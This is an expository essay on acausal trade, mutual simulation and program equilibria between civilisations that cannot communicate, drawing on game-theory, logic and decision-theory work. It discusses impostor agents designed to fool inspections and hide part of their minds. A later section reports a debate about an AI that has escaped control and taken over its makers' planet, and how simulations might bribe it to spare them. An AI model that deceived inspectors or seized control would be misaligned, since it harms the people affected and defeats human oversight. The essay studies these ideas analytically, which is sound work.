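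The prisoner's dilemma shows how reliably the inspection must detect impostors. Suppose every sincere agent passes and receives 3. An impostor passes with probability *f*, then defects against a cooperator and receives 5. If it fails, both sides defect and it receives 1. Its average is 1 + 4*f*, which is more than 3 whenever *f* is above ½, so the predictor has to catch at least half of all impostors to keep them from doing better than sincere agents.

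Catching half of the impostors may be difficult because an impostor can design itself to pass. A test that correctly judges 95% of ordinary agents might fail against every agent built to fool it. An insincere agent has even more reason to make its mind seem easy to read than a sincere agent has to make its mind readable. It could keep one small part of itself obscure, then cooperate with observers who can understand that part and cheat all the others. A predictor that understands most of such a mind, and judges the obscure part by the rest, would wrongly expect the agent to cooperate with it.

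So "the music-lovers probably reason as we do" is a weak reason for the wilderness-lovers to give up a planet. The music-lovers can't send them misleading messages, which rules out the most common form of deception. But the music-lovers could still reason the same way up to the last step, notice that the wilderness-lovers' model of them is too coarse to include that step, and keep their own planet.

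### When one player can pay to simulate the other

Better prediction usually takes more resources, so an agent has to decide whether it is worth them. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study this choice in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. They take an ordinary two-player game and give one player an extra option. At a cost *c*, that player can perfectly simulate the other, learn which action the other will take, and choose the best response. The simulated player can't tell whether this has happened.

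In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, the two sides share a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble gets all $150,000. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
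| Simulate, then trust only a cooperator | 25 − *c*, 25 | −*c*, 0 |

Without the third row, which lets Alice simulate Bobble, Alice walks out because Bobble would do better by defecting if she trusted it. The third row adds a second equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing theirs alone. Both players have to randomise in this equilibrium. If Alice always simulated and Bobble always cooperated, Alice would do better by trusting Bobble blindly, since simulating lowers her payoff, and Bobble would then be tempted to defect.

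Let *d* be the probability that Bobble's AI defects. Trusting blindly costs Alice an extra 100*d* compared with simulating for free, so she is indifferent between the two when 100*d* = *c*. Let *t* be the probability that Alice trusts blindly, and suppose she simulates the rest of the time. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating and 150*t* by defecting, so it is indifferent when *t* = 1/6. The equilibrium is therefore

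*d* = *c*/100, *t* = 1/6,

and Alice simulates five times out of six. On average she receives 25(1 − *c*/100) − *c* = 25 − 1.25*c*, and Bobble receives 25. At a cost of $7,000, the AI defects 7% of the time and Alice gains $16,250. She gains something at any cost below $20,000. Cheaper simulation doesn't make her simulate more often. It makes Bobble cheat less often.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players in a class of such games they call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could visibly commit to an action first. Except when certain payoffs tie, simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both, as long as simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks out, often remains, so the players may not reach the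 better one.

Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose one person proposes a joint business that would earn each partner 100. The second partner will keep the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first could guess the password and steal the money for a payoff of 200, but there are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess means jail, with a payoff of −999. So the first partner doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. If the first partner could cheaply simulate the second choosing a password, the theft would be safe and profitable. The second partner, who would end up with −10, foresees this and refuses the deal, so both lose the 100 they would have earned if the password had been harder to predict.

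All these results assume that the simulation reveals the exact action, including the outcome of any randomising. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, drop that assumption and let the simulator learn only the probabilities. In a similar trust game, where cooperation earns each side 20, the benefit of simulation disappears. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she will trust any AI that cooperates more than 100/120 of the time, or about 83%, so Bob, who supplies the AI, has no reason to make it cooperate more often than that. But at 83% her expected gain is zero, which doesn't cover the cost of simulating, so she stops simulating and then walks out. Aaronson's remark that probabilities are enough for Newcomb's predictor therefore doesn't apply to opponents who choose their own probabilities. Cooperation returns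 if Alice can also choose partial trust, which is safer. She then switches to partial trust when the AI's cooperation rate falls below about 88%, which gives Bob a reason to keep it above that level.

Energy would rarely be the main limit for a civilisation with a planet at stake. Even if the model tracks ions, simulating an hour of deliberation might take only about 100,000 joules, while the Earth's mass is equivalent to more than 10⁴¹ joules. The other requirements are harder to meet. The simulated agent has to be the same as the real one, and Kovařík and colleagues warn that it must not be able to tell simulation from reality. An impostor that could tell the difference would behave well in every simulation. To catch it, the wilderness-lovers would need to simulate a convincing world as well as a detailed mind.

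### Would the model be someone?

If a detailed enough emulation of a music-lover has experiences, it may also have interests, and running it could wrong it. Whoever runs it creates a being to find out one fact about somebody else, puts it in a false world, and stops it once it has decided. If the decision is painful, such an emulation would really feel the pain. Bostrom's simulation argument depends on the assumption that simulated people have experiences. In Aaronson's view of Newcomb's problem, a fully reliable predictor has made another instance of the person it predicts.

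Better engineering doesn't reduce what the emulated mind goes through. Reversible computing can remove most of the heat from an emulation, but the mind still deliberates for the same hour. Trying a million candidates means a million such hours, and perhaps more, because nobody knows whether running an emulation backwards to clear its memory also involves experience. A coarse model of the reasoning behind one decision probably has no experiences, but it is also the easiest kind for an impostor to fool.

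## Can two agents model each other without an endless regress?

The wilderness-lovers could emulate a music-lover to see whether it leaves a planet wild. But the music-lover may make that decision by emulating a wilderness-lover, who is emulating a music-lover, and so on. If so, each side must wait for the other to decide, and neither can reach a decision.

### Why each computer would have to be the larger

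Suppose Alice's computer emulates Bob's exactly and in real time, while Bob's does the same to Alice's. If Bob's computer has *b* bits of memory, Alice's needs *b* bits to hold the current state of Bob's and at least one more for something of her own, such as her decision. So if Alice's computer has *a* bits, *a* > *b*. By the same argument *b* > *a*, and the two can't both be true. Speed raises the same problem, because each computer would have to take a step for every step of the other, plus some of its own. More matter and energy wouldn't help, because enlarging one computer also enlarges the other's task.

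The argument assumes that Bob's memory could contain anything. It doesn't apply if Bob is Alice's exact double, since she then models him just by making her own decision.

Civilisations that can't exchange signals don't need to emulate each other in real time. Suppose that Alice and Bob start together and each runs the other at a tenth of normal speed. After 1,000 seconds, Alice has seen Bob's first 100 seconds. In that time he saw her first 10 seconds, during which she saw his first second. The chain is finite because the deeper simulations have hardly started. But Alice and Bob can't both wait to see the other's decision before making their own, because each decision would have to come at least ten times as late as the other.

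### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert proved a more general limit that doesn't depend on memory or speed. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) treats anything that predicts, observes or remembers as an "inference device". *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert 2017) gives a simpler version of the theory, whose main definitions follow.

- *U* is the set of possible histories of the universe, each covering all of time.
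- A device is a pair of functions on *U*. Its setup *X* includes the question that someone has put to it. Its conclusion *Y* is its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer occurs in at least one history.
- A device infers a variable if, for every value the variable can take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the variable have this value?" The answer has to be correct in every history that contains that setup.
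- A device infers another device if it infers the other's conclusion.
- Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

The theorem says that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. To prove it, suppose that Alice and Bob are distinguishable and do infer each other. Since Alice infers Bob, some setup makes her answer "Is Bob's answer yes?" correctly, which means that *Y*(Alice) = *Y*(Bob). Since Bob infers Alice, some setup makes him answer "Is Alice's answer no?" correctly, which means that *Y*(Bob) = −*Y*(Alice). They are distinguishable, so some history contains both setups. In that history

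*Y*(Alice) = *Y*(Bob) = −*Y*(Alice),

which is impossible for a number that is either 1 or −1.

The table gives all four combinations of questions. Alice and Bob can both be right in two of them.

| | Bob: "Is Alice's answer yes?" | Bob: "Is Alice's answer no?" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: "Is Bob's answer yes?" | both right if their answers match | one must be wrong |
| Alice: "Is Bob's answer no?" | one must be wrong | both right if their answers differ |

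The proof makes no assumption about the laws of physics. It would hold in a universe with signals faster than light, or with computers more powerful than any we know how to describe. It also doesn't matter when the devices answer. Wolpert points out that a similar limit on single devices applies even if the device answers after the event, or if somebody has written the correct answer into its program. The definition of inference is also lenient, since it counts answers that are right by accident.

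### What the theorem leaves possible

One device can still infer another that can't infer it back. In a group where every pair is distinguishable, at most one device can infer all the others. Three devices can form a ring in which Alice infers Bob, Bob infers Carol and Carol infers Alice. This works if the number of devices asking a "no" question is always even. Any two can then ask any question, but their questions limit what the third can ask.

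The theorem also covers only guaranteed predictions, so little follows from it about predictions that are usually right. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection, averaged over the two questions. Two distinguishable devices can both get arbitrarily close to 1 if the conflicting combinations of questions are rare enough. If an independent coin toss picks each device's question, the product of their accuracies can't exceed 1/4. Two equally accurate devices can then score at most 1/2 each, which means being right 75% of the time. In the table, they can reach this figure if Alice is right in one of the two conflicting cells and Bob in the other, because each is then right in three cells out of four.

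The contradiction arises only when one agent's answer has to match the second's, and the second's has to be the opposite of the first's. Martin Gardner was in the second agent's position when he wanted to do whatever Hofstadter's other friends did not. Two agents who each want to cooperate if the other does are in the top left cell of the table, where both can be right. So the theorem rules out two infallible general-purpose predictors of each other, but not two agents that correctly expect each other to cooperate.

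### A universe that contains a simulation of itself

A later result seems to support the opposite conclusion. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a universe could contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including the computer itself. He assumes that some program can calculate how the universe changes over time, and that the universe contains a computer able to run any program on data taken from its surroundings.

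A program can compute with its own full text without having to store a description of itself that contains a description of that description, and so on. This follows from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in computer science. Let F be any procedure that a computer can carry out on a program's text and some data. By the theorem, there is a program *n* whose output, for any data, is what F would produce from the text of *n* and those data. We can build *n* as follows.

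1. Write a template with a blank in it. Its instructions are: "Take the text in the blank, put a copy of that text into its own blank, and call the result *n*. Then apply F to *n* and the data."
2. Put a copy of the template into the template's blank. This completes the program.
3. Run it. The program takes the template from the blank and puts a copy into the template's own blank, which reproduces the program's entire text. It then applies F to that text and the data.

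The program contains only one spare copy of the template and can rebuild the rest, so it needs no endless series of descriptions. Wolpert uses an F that calculates the state of the universe at some future time from the computer's initial program and the state of everything around the computer. The finished program therefore outputs the state of the universe at that time, including that of the computer running it.

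A computer simulating a world that includes itself always finishes its description of a moment after that moment has passed. If it had finished by then, its memory at that moment would contain a description of both the memory and everything outside the computer, so the memory would have to be longer than itself. The same obstacle stops Alice and Bob from emulating each other in real time.

In one of Wolpert's examples, a computer works out the combined state of itself and its surroundings at a chosen moment. It reads in the state of its surroundings and then only counts until that moment, so its own state at that moment is easy to work out. Afterwards it calculates the state its surroundings were in and combines the two states. Wolpert regards this as a mild form of cheating, but shows that the computer can repeat the procedure to describe a series of moments, each a little after it has passed.

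He also assumes that the computer's memory can grow without limit and that its surroundings have finitely many possible states. He explicitly leaves aside whether such a computer is physically possible. His "universe" may be a simplified description of part of one. His result is therefore compatible with the Bekenstein bound, which prevents any computer inside the visible universe from storing a fully detailed description of that universe.

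The two results would still be compatible if the memory were available, because they concern different facts. The delay alone doesn't explain this, since the inference theorem holds whatever the order of events. A device that must answer "Is your answer to this question no?" will be wrong whatever it says and however long it waits. A self-simulating computer doesn't have to answer such a question, because it describes its own state at a time before its final output exists. This limits how much self-simulation could help the wilderness-lovers, who want to know the music-lovers' final decision. A description of the music-lovers before they decide might not reveal it.

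### Programs that read each other

The recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text. Game theorists have studied programs that can also read each other's text. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other programs and then chooses an action for the player. The programs are in equilibrium if no player can gain by submitting a different one.

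*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with a simple program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching programs, because the other player's program would then defect. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz used programs of this kind to prove a "folk theorem". Roughly, the theorem is that an equilibrium can produce any outcome the players could reach by independent strategies, as long as each gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. But these equilibria are very fragile, because two versions of the same program defect against each other if their wording differs even slightly.

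A program that responds to behaviour would be more robust. It could simulate its opponent and do whatever the opponent does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem by giving the program a small probability ε of cooperating without running the simulation.

1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent's program playing against this one, and copy its action.

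When two of these programs meet, each may simulate the other, which may simulate the first, and so on. At every level, the program cooperates outright with probability ε, so eventually one does. Each program above it then copies that cooperation, up to and including the real player.

Let *m* be the average number of program runs in such a chain, counting the real one. The chain always includes one run, and with probability 1 − ε it continues with another program in the same position. Therefore

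*m* = 1 + (1 − ε)*m*, which gives *m* = 1/ε.

The program can't use too large an ε, because an opponent could exploit its unconditional cooperation. Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that the opponent submits some other program, which defects with probability *q*. The simulated opponent runs the same program and so also defects with probability *q*. Oesterheld's program therefore defects with probability *d* = (1 − ε)*q*. The two real actions are independent, so the opponent's average payoff is

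3(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) + 5*q*(1 − *d*) + *qd* = 3 + (3ε − 1)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

An opponent that always cooperates gets 3. If ε is at most 1/3, neither of the other two terms can be positive, so no opponent can do better than 3. If ε is larger, an opponent can gain by defecting occasionally. With ε = 0.4, for example, defecting one time in six raises its average payoff to about 3.017. Checking only opponents that always defect would wrongly allow ε as high as 1/2.

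So ε = 1/3 is small enough, and each player's chain then has three runs on average and more than ten less than 2% of the time. The calculation holds for every program the opponent could submit, provided that the program finishes and cannot tell when it is being simulated.

Three runs would take little energy even if the programs were emulated minds, but the energy also depends on how the nesting works. Suppose that emulating one step of another computer takes *s* steps. A simulation inside a simulation then takes *s*² steps for each of its own, and the average total is proportional to

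1 + (1 − ε)*s* + (1 − ε)²*s*² + …

With ε = 1/3, this sum is infinite if *s* is 1.5 or more, even though every chain ends. To avoid this, the real computer has to run each nested program directly instead of emulating a computer that emulates another. Program games assume direct execution, since one program can call another.

### More than two players

With three players, Oesterheld's program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more. Each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. If ε is below 1/2, that is more than one, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Simulating only one player, chosen at random, doesn't always help. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, one player has to punish whichever of the other two defected first. If it simulates only one of them and sees a defection, it can't tell whether that player defected first or was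 punishing the other.

One solution is to decide in advance how deep the simulations will go. All the programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs with shorter versions of the sequence, made by removing numbers from the front. The simulated programs therefore get smaller counts, and the process stops when the count reaches zero. A simulated program has no way to detect that its sequence has been shortened.

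This process can still take infinitely long on average, because it repeats the same simulations in different branches. But a program that stores its results needs to run only one simulation per player at each level, so its average running time is finite. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can achieve nearly all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem in equilibrium, as well as some that require players to coordinate their random choices.

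Cooper and colleagues show that without shared random numbers, no program based on simulation can achieve everything in Tennenholtz's theorem. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. Punishing a cheat can require two pirates to each hire a lawyer. A pirate can submit a program that defects three-quarters of the time and makes the same choice at every level of a simulation. The other two then detect the cheating independently, so often only one of them reacts. The cheat averages more than 10.6 pieces however the other two respond.

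Civilisations that have never been in contact would struggle to agree on a shared source of random numbers, but they may not need one to trade planets. Cooper and colleagues prove that independent random numbers are enough if each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. A trade in planets meets this condition if each planet received adds a fixed value and each planet given up subtracts a fixed value.

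### Recursive joint simulation

Players could also watch a single simulation together. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that has the code of two AI agents. Before the agents play the prisoner's dilemma, the device shows them both a simulation of themselves playing it. Only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs.

One simulation isn't enough to produce cooperation. Agents who have just watched a simulation know they are real, so they have nothing to lose by defecting. The simulated agents can work this out, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

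In the recursive version, the simulated agents also have a device, so they watch a simulation before they act, and the agents in that simulation do the same. To prevent an endless chain, the device has some chance, such as 1%, of not running a simulation. An agent who has watched 40 nested simulations can't tell whether it is real or is itself being watched. At 1%, there are 100 levels on average, including the real one, so any particular agent is very probably simulated.

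Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen the other defect at some level. An agent that defects gains if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents watching will see it defect, and the real opponent will defect. Let *p* be the probability of refusal, which is also the probability that nobody is watching. With the usual payoffs, defecting yields 5*p* + (1 − *p*) on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. Cooperation is therefore stable if *p* is at most 1/2, and an average of two levels is enough.

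Kovařík and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with future rounds counting for less. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. Results about repeated games therefore apply, including the folk theorems, which allow unfair outcomes as well as good ones. For example, one agent could threaten to defect forever unless the other accepts being exploited whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten.

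Distant civilisations couldn't share a device like this. But Cooper and colleagues point out that their programs with shared random numbers do the same job without one, because each player runs its own copy of the simulations.

### Replacing simulations with proofs

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that simulation is an inefficient way for distant agents to reach agreement. He thinks they would do better to write out arguments about each other, because an argument can refer to itself without causing an endless regress.

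The simplest example is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When two of these programs meet, each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that the proof exists despite the apparent circularity. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P were provable, then each program's cooperation would be provable, so each would find the proof and cooperate, and P would be true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

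Löb's theorem takes some work to prove. A more recent result by James Payor, known as Payor's lemma, needs only a few steps and works for any number of agents. Let E be the statement that everyone cooperates. Each agent follows the rule "cooperate if you can prove that, *if E is provable, then E is true*." Call the italicised statement S. If S is provable, everyone finds the proof and cooperates, so the agents' rules guarantee that

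if S is provable, then E is true.

The rest of the argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose E is provable. Then S is provable too, because anyone who has proved E can immediately add "so if E is provable, E is true".
2. If S is provable, the rules make E true.
3. Together, these two steps show that if E is provable, then E is true. That is exactly S, so S now has a proof.
4. Since S is provable, everyone cooperates.

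This argument requires no prior assumption that anyone will cooperate, and no agent simulates another. It doesn't get longer when more players join, whereas Oesterheld's original program already fails with three. The agents' programs need not be identical, as long as each agent can verify that the others follow the rule. If the logical system proves only true statements, no agent will cooperate with one that is going to defect.

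### What proofs cost

Cooper and colleagues object that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what an opponent will do, for instance if it is a large neural network. Anyone with a copy of the opponent can still run it, so Oesterheld's program works against opponents whose inner workings nobody understands, and treats two programs alike if they behave alike.

Finding a proof can also take far more computation than checking one. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, far more than the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimates all visible matter could have performed so far. Agents that tried strings at random would never find even a short proof, so agents would have to recognise the situation and use a known form of argument, such as Payor's. Critch has proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that give up after a limited search, so cooperation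 doesn't require unlimited computing power. But if the limit is too low for the programs to find the proof they need, two programs that would otherwise cooperate will defect.

Critch is probably right that agents with simple rules who can read each other's programs can replace an unlimited series of simulations with a few lines of argument. He is less convincing about agents like human beings, whose decisions don't follow from any short rule. The only available proof of what an emulated brain decides may be a complete record of the emulation running, which takes as much computation to produce as the simulation it was meant to replace.

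Agents could combine the two methods by simulating whatever they can't analyse and using a proof to avoid the regress. For example, a music-lover might judge a planet's worth in a complicated way but follow a simple rule about when to cooperate. The wilderness-lovers would then have to simulate only its judgement of the planet's worth, which doesn't require the music-lover to simulate them. They would still need the text of its program, which they can't receive by any signal.

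## Can an agent work out which distant agents exist and deal with them?

Even with unlimited computing power, the wilderness-lovers wouldn't know which mind to emulate. They can't scan the music-lovers or read their programs, and they don't even know that the music-lovers exist.

They do have indirect evidence. If the laws of physics are the same everywhere, their astronomers can estimate how common suitable planets are. Their biologists can guess what evolution tends to produce, such as animals that care for their young and remember who has helped them. Their own civilisation is one example of how the process can turn out. But all of this is evidence about kinds of civilisation and how common each kind is, not about any particular civilisation.

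### The search budget

A civilisation with enough computing power might try to run possible histories until it had covered all the likely ones. By Lloyd's estimate, the matter in the visible universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations so far. Simulating every human life to date might take 10³⁵, which is within the range that Bostrom gives. All that matter could therefore have run

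10¹²⁰ ÷ 10³⁵ = 10⁸⁵ histories.

This is about 2²⁸², so the search could cover every combination of answers to 282 yes-or-no questions about how history went.

History depends on far more than 282 such questions. Each human conception involves one sperm cell out of roughly 100 million, so eleven conceptions have about 10⁸⁸ possible outcomes, a thousand times more than the search could cover. Bostrom counts 100 billion human lives, so even if only the sperm cell could vary, the number of possible human histories would have about 800 billion digits.

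More computing power hardly helps, because a computer a million times more powerful could cover the answers to only 20 more questions. The figure of 10³⁵ operations also applies only if each history starts with human beings already in place. A civilisation that had to simulate the evolution of an unknown species first would need more operations for each history, so it could run fewer.

Most differences between histories probably wouldn't affect whether anyone leaves a planet wild, and nobody knows whether the number that would is five or five million. Simulating a history doesn't show that it happened anywhere. But if the simulators use the right laws and realistic starting conditions, each run is a random sample of what nature produces. A few thousand runs could show roughly how common music-lovers are, without locating any of them.

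### Paying someone you can't identify

Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, thinks this ignorance severely limits what distant civilisations can offer a particular agent. He argued about this with David Matolcsi in 2024, in a discussion of a hypothetical AI that has escaped its makers' control and taken over their planet.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests how luckier civilisations, which kept control of their own AIs, could protect the inhabitants of worlds where an AI takes over. After settling a large part of the universe, these civilisations run many simulations of societies that are about to build AI. If a simulated AI takes over but lets the inhabitants keep their planet, the simulators give it ten real planets to use as it likes. A real AI can't tell whether it is in such a simulation. By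 sparing the inhabitants, it gives up one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated. Matolcsi regards this as acausal trade in another form, because the lucky worlds give up planets to save people in the unlucky ones.

Some of the lucky worlds may be other versions of our own. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, and separate branches can't communicate. Soares doubts that the lucky branches would have enough resources to rescue the others. If a civilisation needed 75 coincidences to survive, each with even odds, the surviving branches make up only 1/2⁷⁵ of the total, or about one part in 4 × 10²². The visible universe contains roughly that many stars, so even if the survivors gave away everything they own, they could hardly provide one star for the rest.

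Matolcsi doesn't think the odds are so bad. He also thinks the rescuers could come from branches that split off centuries ago, or from any civilisation similar enough to ours. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares replies that close relatives of a doomed civilisation are nearly all doomed too, while distant aliens have an enormous number of other civilisations to rescue. Rescuers in between have some of both problems.

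The rescuers also need to know whom to rescue. Suppose their evidence leaves N bits of uncertainty, meaning 2ᴺ equally plausible candidates, and they divide a budget equally among them. Each candidate gets 1/2ᴺ of the budget, so each extra bit halves each candidate's share. With ten bits, the share is about a thousandth.

The commenter avturchin suggested that these mistakes might cancel out. If a civilisation tries to pay us and gets the details wrong, it has described somebody else, and another civilisation's mistake may describe us. This works if every wrong guess fits someone real, but payments to civilisations that don't exist help no one. Soares's argument therefore concerns only the excess uncertainty, which is the uncertainty the rescuers have beyond what they would have if they knew exactly which civilisations nature produces.

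Soares uses a box of gas to show why the excess could be large. Suppose that all the gas was once in the left half of the box and has long since spread out. It is easy to invent a plausible current arrangement of the molecules, but nearly all such arrangements are wrong, because running them backwards in time wouldn't return the gas to the left half. In an invented arrangement, each molecule could have started in either half, so with *n* molecules only about one plausible arrangement in 2ⁿ has the right past. With 282 molecules, a search for one of these arrangements would use up the whole budget of 10⁸⁵ attempts.

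The reliable method is to start with the gas on the left and run it forward. Inventing an arrangement for ten minutes ago and starting from there would hardly help, because the gas had already spread out by then. Soares suspects that the rescuers might similarly have to simulate much of cosmic history from the Big Bang to learn which civilisations really arise. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because two civilisations can differ in countless molecular details and still want the same things.

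### Does the simulated agent have to match the real one?

Matolcsi replied that his plan doesn't require the rescuers to identify anyone. They don't need to guess what a real AI wants, since they can see what each simulated AI wants and reward it accordingly.

He imagines a universe with only two AIs, a real one and one in a simulation run by aliens. One wants paperclips and the other wants corkscrews, and their worlds look quite different. Both know the situation, but neither knows which of them is real. If the simulated AI gives up a simulated planet, it receives ten real ones. If the real AI gives up a planet, it gets nothing. An AI that gives up a planet therefore has an even chance of gaining ten or losing one, an average gain of 4.5. Both AIs give up a planet, so the aliens have changed what the real AI does without modelling it.

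Soares objected that the story works only because someone has told the AIs that there are just two of them. A real AI would have to work out how likely anyone was to simulate an AI like itself. Suppose it gives probability *p* to having arisen naturally. If the simulators choose blindly among 2ᴺ kinds of AI, the probability that it is one of their simulations is only about *p*/2ᴺ. To make the two probabilities similar, they would have to simulate about 2ᴺ AIs, and nobody would have enough planets to give ten to each.

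Matolcsi answered that the AI is as ignorant as the simulators. It can't tell whether nature produces AIs of its kind, so the factor of 1/2ᴺ applies whether the AI is real or simulated, and cancels. Suppose half of all civilisations keep control of their AI, and each of those simulates two takeovers. There are two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should assign a probability of 2/3 to being simulated. It will also notice details such as the strength of gravity and the number of eyes its makers have, but these are equally surprising whether it is real or simulated.

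A numerical example shows how both calculations can be right. Suppose a million kinds of AI seem equally plausible, but only 1,000 of them arise naturally, once each. Simulators don't know which ones, so they pick 2,000 of the million at random.

| | Real AIs | Simulated AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds that arise naturally | 1,000 | about 2 |
| Kinds that never arise naturally | 0 | about 1,998 |

Soares says that an AI that could find out that its kind arises naturally would be 99.8% sure that it was real. Matolcsi says that an AI that can't find this out could be any of the 3,000, two-thirds of which are simulated. The value of the simulators' offer also depends on whether an AI can find this out. All the AIs together would give up 1,000 real planets and receive 20,000, while the kinds that arise naturally would give up those 1,000 and receive about 20.

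Soares and Matolcsi disagree about what a mind should believe when it can't do the calculation that would settle the question. Soares thinks it should assume that it belongs to a natural kind, because that would explain its experiences much more simply. Another commenter, dxu, defended this with the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's rule, which halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. A program for a simulated AI has to describe the universe, then pick out a civilisation in it and one of that civilisation's simulations. Matolcsi replied that picking out a computer on a distant planet takes no more bits than picking out the Earth. Soares agreed that this would be true if only one simulation were possible, but said that choosing among 2ᴺ possible simulations takes N more bits.

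Soares also argued that the assumption does no harm, because the minds that would be wrong to make it don't exist. He admitted that this step feels like a trick, and that nobody has a good theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should reason. In the example, though, 1,998 such minds do exist, inside the simulations. Matolcsi therefore has the better argument about an AI that can't check whether it is simulated. His plan depends on this ignorance, since it rewards only AIs that bind themselves to spare the inhabitants before they are clever enough to find out. It offers much less to a mature civilisation that could work out which kinds arise naturally. Soares's exponential loss also remains whenever the payment has to go to one particular partner.

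Rival simulators could spoil the plan even if the AI is ignorant. Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that wins control of its universe could run simulations that reward young AIs for *not* sparing anyone. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources compared with providing the rewards. People may be willing to give up ten distant planets to save their own, but an AI that values every planet equally gains nothing by giving up more than one planet to get one.

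### Sampling and free-riding

Civilisations might also simulate each other to find out what trades are possible. Davidson (2026), in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, thinks such traders would most want to simulate a world like ours, which may soon be able to make binding long-term deals. Even a simulation run for entertainment would show who ends up in power and what they value, and its owner could sell that information to neighbours who trade.

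One commenter replied that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each can simulate only a sample and base its trades on statistics. A civilisation might then keep its own planets and still collect gifts from others that never simulated it in particular. If enough civilisations did this, trade could collapse.

This is the usual free-rider problem with public goods. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that a society could overcome it through taxation, but taxation isn't possible between civilisations that can't reach each other.

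In the discussion, someone who appears to be Davidson replies that more civilisations also means more simulators. If there are *M* civilisations and each simulates *k* others, there are *Mk* simulations in all, so each civilisation is simulated *k* times on average, however large *M* is. If each runs a million simulations, a civilisation picked at random is almost certain to be simulated at least once. Each could then give only to those it has seen giving to others. Suppose the giver loses *c* with each gift and the recipient gains *b*. An honest civilisation gains *k*(*b* − *c*). A free-rider would gain *kb* if the others gave to everyone, but gains nothing if they give only to givers.

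The reply itself raises the question of whether civilisations could ever reach this arrangement. One difficulty is that checking whether a partner is generous requires simulating the partner's own simulations. If a civilisation has a million partners, and each of those has a million partners, it must simulate 10¹² histories, which takes about 10⁴⁷ operations. Each further level multiplies the total by a million, so the universe's 10¹²⁰ operations would cover only fourteen levels in all. The civilisations could shorten the chain of simulations by stopping at random, as Oesterheld's programs do.

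Soares's point about excess uncertainty is a bigger obstacle. The average of *k* holds only if every simulation matches somebody real. With 20 bits of excess uncertainty, a million simulations per civilisation would match each real one only about once. With 30 bits, the same number would match fewer than one civilisation in a thousand, so free-riding would be quite safe.

The reply also proposes that simulators insert their own civilisation into the sample that a simulated partner examines, to guarantee that the trade goes both ways. The simulators would learn how the simulated partner treats them, but the real partner chooses its own sample, which may not include them.

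Another commenter questions whether the simulators would use a decision theory that recommends acausal trade. The reply is that even a causal decision theorist could trade this way, because if it might be in a simulation, cooperating might cause the simulators to reward it.

### Cooperating without finding a partner

In evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent doesn't have to search for, identify or simulate the agents it cooperates with. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) explains the idea with a variant of Hofstadter's experiment. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter. Anyone who cooperates gives the other 19 people $2 each, and anyone who defects keeps $5. Each person gets $38 if everyone cooperates, but only $5 if everyone defects.

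The participants don't have to be exact copies for cooperation to pay. Suppose that my cooperating makes each of the others more likely to cooperate by an amount δ. I give up $5 and can expect an extra

19 × $2 × δ = $38δ,

so cooperating is better if δ is above 5/38, or about 13%. With a million participants, δ has to be only about 2.5 in a million. Very weak correlations can therefore be enough in a large universe, provided that each gift benefits everyone, as it does in this game.

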